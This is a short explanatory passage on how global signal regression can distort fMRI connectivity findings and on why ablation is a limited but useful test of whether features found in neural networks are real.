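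Repeating an analysis without subtraction can show how much the result depends on it. *Network-Based Analysis Reveals Functional Connectivity Related to Internet Addiction Tendency* reports such a check on brain scans, in which only 22.91% of the connections found without global signal regression overlapped with those in the original analysis. This disagreement doesn't show which result is wrong. Murphy and Fox point out that a finding that appears only after the correction may be real but previously hidden by the global signal. An experiment that varies the local and global signals independently can often show which result is right. In one condition of the breath-holding study, the checkerboard appeared at random times, so the visual signal was unrelated to the breath-holding, and regression left it almost intact.

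Ablation comes closest to testing whether a feature matters, but ablating a false feature can also change the network's output. In the example with three independent units, setting the first remainder to zero would replace unit 1's own signal with the average of all three. The output would probably change, even though the regression alone created the apparent opposition between the units. Ablating a real feature may also have no effect, because other parts of the network may compensate. Ablation is most persuasive when it affects only the inputs on which the feature is active, as when removing one small refusal direction changed the model's response to a single family of prompts.
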